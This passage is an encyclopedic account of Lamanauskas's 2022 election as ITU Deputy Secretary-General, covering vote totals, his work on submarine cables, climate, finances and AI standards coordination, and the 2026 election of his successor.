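Purcell was Samoa's telecoms regulator. She had worked at the ITU from 2009 to 2016, first on a project in 14 Pacific countries and then as head of the division for the least developed, landlocked and small island states. From 2018 to 2020 she was acting head of the Commonwealth Telecommunications Organisation. She had also led the reform that opened Samoa's mobile market to competition.

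She told ITU News Magazine (2022) that her priorities were to keep the ITU relevant, build skills in poorer countries and make its three technical sectors work together. Her most practical idea was to offer countries a single package of development help, standards and spectrum advice, instead of leaving them to deal with each sector separately. As an example of her ability to build consensus, she cited the ITU's 2006 development conference, where she persuaded members to extend a programme for the least developed countries to small island states, with no country opposed.

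All three candidates wanted better coordination inside the ITU, and both Purcell and Lamanauskas wanted stronger regional offices. Only Lamanauskas made climate one of his top three priorities. *ITU Election*, from the trade site 6GWorld, predicted "real competition" for the post, and Cha, citing South Korea's science ministry, reported that a close contest with Lamanauskas was likely.

### The votes of 29 September 2022

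Members elected the Secretary-General first, in the morning. Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States stood against Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy minister of telecommunications in Russia. Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine had begun seven months earlier, and *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022), by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, links the political tension to the unusual attention that year's elections received. Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25 and became the first woman elected to lead the ITU. According to ITU's *Minutes of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (2022), Ismailov congratulated her, and Russia's delegate offered to work with her on the basis of "mutual respect and equality".

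Ismailov had once been president of VimpelCom, the Russian arm of Lamanauskas's former employer VEON. The two men ran for different posts, although the trade publication Capacity wrote that Lamanauskas "thus beats" Ismailov.

The conference elected the Deputy Secretary-General that afternoon, when every delegation already knew who the Secretary-General would be. The election figures come from ITU's *Procès-verbal de la septième séance plénière* (2022), the French minutes of the session.

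| | Secretary-General | Deputy Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot papers deposited | 172 | 179 |
| Invalid papers | 4 | 1 |
| Abstentions | 4 | 2 |
| Votes counted | 164 | 176 |
| Majority required | 83 | 89 |
| Result | Bogdan-Martin 139, Ismailov 25 | Lamanauskas 105, Lee 59, Purcell 12 |

The three candidates received 176 votes in total, so the winner needed at least 89. Lamanauskas won in the first round with 59.7% of the vote, 16 votes more than he needed, although the Koreans had expected a close contest. Lee received 33.5% and Purcell 6.8%.

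Sources give two different totals for this vote. The ITU (2022) results page lists 179 Member States as "present and voting", while RRT says 176 countries voted. According to the minutes, 179 delegations deposited ballot papers, but one was invalid and two were abstentions, leaving 176. The ITU's page therefore mislabels its number. It also gives the required majority as 89, which is correct for 176 votes, whereas 179 would require 90. Lamanauskas would have won easily on either count.

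### How Lithuania and others read the result

Lithuania's transport ministry noted that no Lithuanian had ever won such a high position in the United Nations, and credited "unprecedented inter-institutional cooperation". Skuodis said the election proved that world-class expertise in the field could grow in Lithuania, and stressed the ITU's importance for 5G and Lithuanian business. RRT called the election an important recognition of the country. Lamanauskas thanked "the whole of Lithuania".

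This is slightly at odds with the duties of the post, since a Deputy Secretary-General works for all the members, and Lamanauskas had campaigned on the ITU's neutrality. But South Korea had similar hopes for Lee. A source in the Korean telecoms industry told Cha that Lee's election would make it easier to follow global trends and prepare research. Governments pay for these campaigns and, unsurprisingly, expect some benefit at home.

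*New ITU Secretary General* (2022), from CENTR, an association of European country-domain registries, describes Bogdan-Martin and Lamanauskas as giving the organisation "a more western face" and notes that Russia lost its seat on the ITU Council at the same conference. That phrase fairly describes the winners but does not explain why they won.

There is little direct evidence on that. The ballot was secret, and the contest ended in one round, so no candidate withdrew in a rival's favour and publicly explained why. In the Development Bureau contest, by contrast, Pakistan's delegate stressed the need for leaders from developing countries when he withdrew Pakistan's candidate in favour of Zavazava. The speeches after Lamanauskas's victory don't provide evidence either, because delegates from 39 countries congratulated him, including Ukraine, Vanuatu, South Korea and Russia, which spoke for a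 regional group of post-Soviet states.

Before the vote, a Korean ministry official said that Lee's support came mainly from developing countries, including African ones. The official was promoting Lee at the time, and nobody can check the claim against the ballots.

Even if all 27 EU members voted for Lamanauskas, their common candidate, at least 78 of his 105 votes came from other countries. At least 34 of the states that had voted for Bogdan-Martin in the morning did not vote for him in the afternoon.

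## Work as Deputy Secretary-General, 2023 to 2026

Lamanauskas took office on 1 January 2023 in a post with few powers of its own. Under the ITU's constitution, the Deputy Secretary-General answers to the Secretary-General, helps her with her duties, carries out the tasks she gives him and stands in for her when she is away. He also sits on the Coordination Committee with her and the three directors. The committee advises her on administration and finance, and he chairs it in her absence. Like the other elected officials, he may not take instructions from any government, including Lithuania's, which campaigned for him.

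The ITU's Convention, a treaty that accompanies its constitution and covers how its offices work, lists the functions of each Bureau director but adds little about the deputy, beyond letting him attend conferences as an adviser. In 2014 Argentina, Brazil, Canada and Uruguay proposed amending both treaties to give the deputy a role in overseeing how the General Secretariat runs and uses its resources (ITU, *Duties and functions of the Deputy Secretary-General*, 2014). The constitution still has no such clause. Instead, a conference resolution requires the Secretary-General to issue a directive listing the deputy's tasks and submit it to the ITU Council, the 48 Member States that govern the organisation between conferences.

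Bogdan-Martin set out Lamanauskas's duties on 18 April 2023, three and a half months into his term. ITU's *Tasks and functions of the Deputy Secretary-General* (2023) gave him full authority over conferences and publications, information services, and buildings, including their plans, budget estimates and reports to the Council. For strategic planning, staff and finance, he only supported her by setting and monitoring performance goals. He was also responsible for coordination among the Bureaux.

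His campaign remark that the role was poorly defined was therefore accurate, but his comparison with a chief operating officer was only partly right. He ran the meetings, computers and buildings, as a chief operating officer would, but a chief operating officer usually also has a strong say over money and staff. At the ITU, the Secretary-General is responsible to the Council for all administration and finance.

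According to his speaker biography on the Techritory website, his portfolio includes financial sustainability and operations, investment in digital infrastructure, and digital resilience, as well as contributions to work on emerging technologies and to UN-wide processes. Much of this goes beyond the 2023 directive and overlaps with the work of the Bureaux.

### Investment in networks

The main new effort on his first priority, funding for networks, was the Digital Infrastructure Investment Initiative, which the ITU launched in 2024 in coordination with Brazil's G20 presidency. According to the ITU, its co-leaders are the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the African, Inter-American and Islamic development banks, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm. South Africa's G20 presidency took over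 the coordination in 2025.

The choice of partners made sense, because these institutions can lend or guarantee money and the ITU cannot. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *ITU tasks countries on $1.6tr digital infrastructure investments*, fragmented demand, difficulty executing projects, regulatory and political risk, and often inadequate digital policies keep lenders away. An island network, for example, may be too small to interest a large bank, and a change of licence terms could wipe out its profits. A telecoms agency can help with some of this by advising on regulation, and development banks can take on some of the risk.

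According to his biography, Lamanauskas leads the ITU's work on mobilising such investment. The published outcome of the first phase is a white paper, ITU's *Digital Infrastructure Investment Initiative*. It may help banks and ministries agree on what to fund, but several steps remain before any loan, and more before a working network. The initiative is therefore better evidence that he pursued his pledge than that he fulfilled it.

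Partner2Connect, through which governments, companies and other organisations pledge to support connectivity, had attracted a much larger sum, more than $73 billion, by June 2025 (ITU, 2025). But it held its first roundtables in June 2022, before Lamanauskas took office, when Bogdan-Martin was running the Development Bureau. The total also measures pledges rather than spending, and an operator can pledge an investment it already planned to make.

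### Submarine cables

Lamanauskas's role is easiest to document in the ITU's work on submarine cables. About 500 of these cables carry more than 99% of international data traffic, and they are damaged by ships' anchors, fishing gear and natural hazards. ITU's *International summit outlines steps to improve resilience of submarine telecommunications cables worldwide* (2025) reports an average of 150 to 200 faults a year. A large economy with many cables can usually reroute its traffic, but a small island state with one or two may lose most of its connection until a repair ship arrives. The ship may first need permits to work in national waters.

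In 2024 the ITU and the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry organisation, set up an International Advisory Body on the problem. Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, and the head of Portugal's telecoms regulator, Sandra Maximiano, co-chaired it. Lamanauskas and the ICPC's legal adviser, Kent Bressie, were its executive secretaries. The body had an initial two-year term and planned to meet in person once a year, according to slides from the ITU (2025). Its 42 members came from governments, operators, the cable industry and other sectors. The ITU describes the body's remit as "strictly practical".

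The work stayed on schedule. At a summit in Abuja in February 2025, the members issued a declaration and formed working groups on reducing risks, spreading cables over more routes, and speeding up deployment and repair. More than 160 experts joined the groups. A second summit followed in Porto a year later. Its recommendations included simpler repair permits, better legal frameworks and more help for small islands and landlocked countries, according to ITU's *Porto Summit drives critical cooperation on submarine cable resilience* (2026). Digital Watch's *International consensus emerges on submarine cable governance* reports that the summit drew more than 350 participants from over 70 countries. Lamanauskas described it there as a shift from reacting to failures to preventing them.

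The Advisory Body approved its final report on 10 July 2026 and finished its work, according to ITU's *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026). That was quick for an international committee, and it suited Lamanauskas, who had helped negotiate Vanuatu's first cable and had campaigned on keeping networks working through disasters.

The report consists of recommendations, and governments decide whether to follow them. A better test will be whether countries issue repair permits faster and isolated islands get second cables, and it is too early to tell. Tijani and Maximiano chaired the body and the industry supplied much of the expertise, but Lamanauskas can reasonably claim to have helped organise it and complete its work.

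### Climate

The best-known effort under his second priority is Green Digital Action, a campaign that began in 2023. Lamanauskas described it in a June 2024 keynote, which EuroDIG, a European forum on Internet governance, published as a machine transcript. The campaign asked technology companies to adopt emission targets compatible with 1.5°C of warming and to publish their greenhouse gas data. Its partners were also trying to get companies to apply sustainability standards.

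He estimated that the technology sector produced at least 1.7% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and that AI accounted for a growing share of that. He cited research suggesting that AI could help cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. He did not say how many companies had adopted the targets or how far their emissions had fallen. The request for open data was probably the most useful part, because outsiders cannot check a company's target without that data.

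Climate later became less prominent in how he presented his work. ITU's *Biography* still lists helping the industry cut emissions among his aims, but the Techritory biography doesn't mention climate. He may have continued the work through cable resilience, which also deals with natural hazards. Still, climate has the fewest measurable results of his three priorities.

### Finance and management

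The third priority, a better-run ITU, was the closest to his formal duties, and the results are mixed. For 2025, the ITU budgeted 164.3 million Swiss francs in both income and spending, but took in 167.52 million and spent 156.08 million. About 70% of the resulting surplus of 11.44 million came from underspending.

ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026) attributes the lower spending to strict controls, cautious recruitment and the phasing of projects. The extra income came from publication sales, interest and changes in estimated staff liabilities. According to the paper, these effects were "largely non-recurring or timing-related" and did not lower the ITU's regular costs. For example, filling a vacancy a year late saves one year's salary but does not reduce the cost of the post in later years.

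The secretariat wanted to use the surplus for unfinished work in areas that the 2023 directive had put under Lamanauskas. It asked for 1.44 million francs to modernise its corporate computer systems and 1.5 million to keep its Geneva headquarters running during construction. It also asked for 500,000 francs for extra staff to clear a backlog of satellite filings, the applications through which countries register satellite networks. Processing took about 14 months, and the aim was to cut this to around four. The Radiocommunication Bureau handles these filings, so the delay was not mainly Lamanauskas's responsibility, but the Bureau's ageing software contributed to it.

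One of his smaller promises was to bring more young professionals onto the staff. It led to the ITU's Young Professional Programme, which had six posts in 2026. The secretariat proposed using 1.2 million francs from the surplus to keep the posts through 2027.

Other promises were unfinished. He had wanted stronger regional offices from the start, but the ITU was still reviewing its regional presence in 2025, when the Council approved terms of reference for the review. Councillors also asked for more detailed budget papers that year. Results-based management was still on the agenda in 2026, when Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas, a candidate to succeed him, promised to use it to refine the ITU's strategic planning.

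Bereaux's role also makes it harder to say who deserves credit for the finances. From November 2023 he set up the team that planned the ITU's internal reform, and in May 2024 he became its chief of administration and finance, overseeing finance, human resources and procurement. This account comes from his own campaign paper, published by ITU, which naturally presents his work favourably and lists the finance post as "acting". It still shows that another senior official was in daily charge of the money and staff for more than half of Lamanauskas's term.

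In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Fiona Alexander (2026), a former US official who oversaw the handover of the Internet's naming functions, credits Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin with overhauling internal operations and delivering a surplus through tighter spending and AI-driven savings in translation. This fits the ITU constitution, which makes the Secretary-General responsible for the finances. But the translation savings probably came from the conferences and publications department, which Lamanauskas ran.

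*Resolutions and Decisions of the Council of the International Telecommunication Union* records that the ITU had also made savings in its 2023 and 2024 budgets. Bereaux took over finance after the 2023 savings, so he cannot have started the pattern in that job. Lamanauskas defended the 2026 to 2027 budget before the Council in June 2025, stressing financial prudence and the secretariat's collaborative preparation. He has a fair claim to credit for savings in his own departments, but a much weaker one for the surplus as a whole.

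### Artificial intelligence and UN coordination

His 2022 platform did not include AI, but he spent a good deal of his time in office on it. By June 2024 he was co-chairing the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI with Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The group has coordinated the AI work of UN bodies since 2020. Its main use is to keep agencies from duplicating or contradicting one another, and it has no power to regulate companies or governments.

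Under the two chairs, the group produced a paper on AI governance in which it identified more than 50 existing UN instruments. About half applied directly to AI, and the rest covered related fields such as data and cybersecurity. In a separate report, the ITU counted over 400 AI projects across 47 UN bodies, which helps explain why the UN wanted a coordinating group.

In May 2024 the ITU held its first AI Governance Day in Geneva. Participants included 70 ministers, regulators and other senior policymakers, more than 100 representatives of industry and academia, and 25 from the UN. According to Lamanauskas, more than half of the participants came from developing countries, and a minister from Bangladesh said such countries were often missing from talks on AI rules. The ITU also agreed with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission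 (IEC) to coordinate their AI standards.

That cooperation led to the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, opened it, and Lamanauskas spoke for the ITU after the presidents of ISO and the IEC. He said the ITU had published about 70 AI-related standards and was developing more than 200, according to a participant's account, the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *AI in the Service of Society Through International Standards*. Eighteen months earlier, he had given a combined total of around 200 published and planned standards.

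In their Seoul Statement, the three organisations committed to consider the social effects of AI when writing standards, study how standards and human rights affect each other, involve a wider range of people, and work with companies on training. The Serbian account describes the second commitment as embedding human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The text in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) is weaker: it commits the organisations to "deepen the understanding" of that relationship and adds that standards should take human rights into account. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries, but the ITU later counted about 270 from 49.

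Lamanauskas's main public position is that exclusion from AI is one of the technology's greatest risks. In 2024 he listed disinformation, biased systems and military use among the dangers, and noted fears of an existential threat without saying whether they were justified. He spent more time on the 2.6 billion people offline and on an ITU survey in which 85% of countries had no regulatory framework for AI. Because treaties take years, he wanted governments to use the institutions and rules they already had. In Seoul he warned that conflicting rules would create uncertainty, particularly for developing countries, and called for human rights, safety and security to remain priorities.

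A practical argument for this is that a small country cannot easily write its own technical tests for AI but can borrow an international standard. The position also suits an ITU official, because relying on existing institutions gives more work to the ITU. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so they cannot replace the regulation that most of the surveyed countries lacked.

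His UN-wide work outside AI is harder to trace. The ITU has a leading role in the UN Working Group on Digital Technologies, which supports the Global Digital Compact, a set of goals for digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. His biography mentions contributions to such processes in general terms but does not credit him with a particular text or decision.

### The 2026 election and the handover

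Lamanauskas could have sought a second term, but he did not stand at PP-26, which met in Doha in November 2026. ITU's *Elections* lists Bereaux, Carlos Baigorri of Brazil and Adel Darwish of Bahrain as the candidates for his post. Lithuania's only candidate for any office was Jorūnė Mikulėnaitė-Baušienė, who sought a seat on the Radio Regulations Board, the part-time body that rules on disputes over frequencies. The board's term runs from 2027 to 2030, according to the Lithuanian news agency ELTA's *Susisiekimo ministras J. Taminskas pradeda vizitą Dohoje*.

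No public explanation for his decision has come to light from him or the Lithuanian government, and his next post is also unknown. The missing candidacy does not show how well he did the job, since officials leave elected posts for many reasons, including personal ones, and governments sometimes choose to focus their diplomatic effort elsewhere.

Members re-elected Bogdan-Martin, who ran unopposed, on 12 November. She received 164 of the 173 votes, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* (2026). The contest for deputy ended the next day and was much closer than in 2022, when Lamanauskas won in the first round. TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026) reports that Darwish received 54 votes in each of the first three ballots. Baigorri had 56 in the first two, then fell to 51 and dropped out.

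Darwish won the election to succeed Lamanauskas with 90 of 177 votes in the final round. If all 177 were valid, he needed 89, and his opponent Bereaux, who had overseen the ITU's finances, received 87. If turnout was similar in the earlier rounds, Bereaux had led all of them, with roughly 67 votes in the first two and 72 in the third. Most of Baigorri's supporters must then have voted for Darwish in the final round.

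Darwish has directed the ITU's regional office for the Arab states since 2020 and comes from the country where Lamanauskas was once deputy head of the telecoms regulator. He and the other elected officials are due to start on 1 January 2027. Submarine cable resilience and AI standards, two subjects that Lamanauskas worked on, are among the priorities PP-26 set for the ITU for the next four years, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Darwish will not necessarily take them over, since Bogdan-Martin decides her new deputy's tasks.
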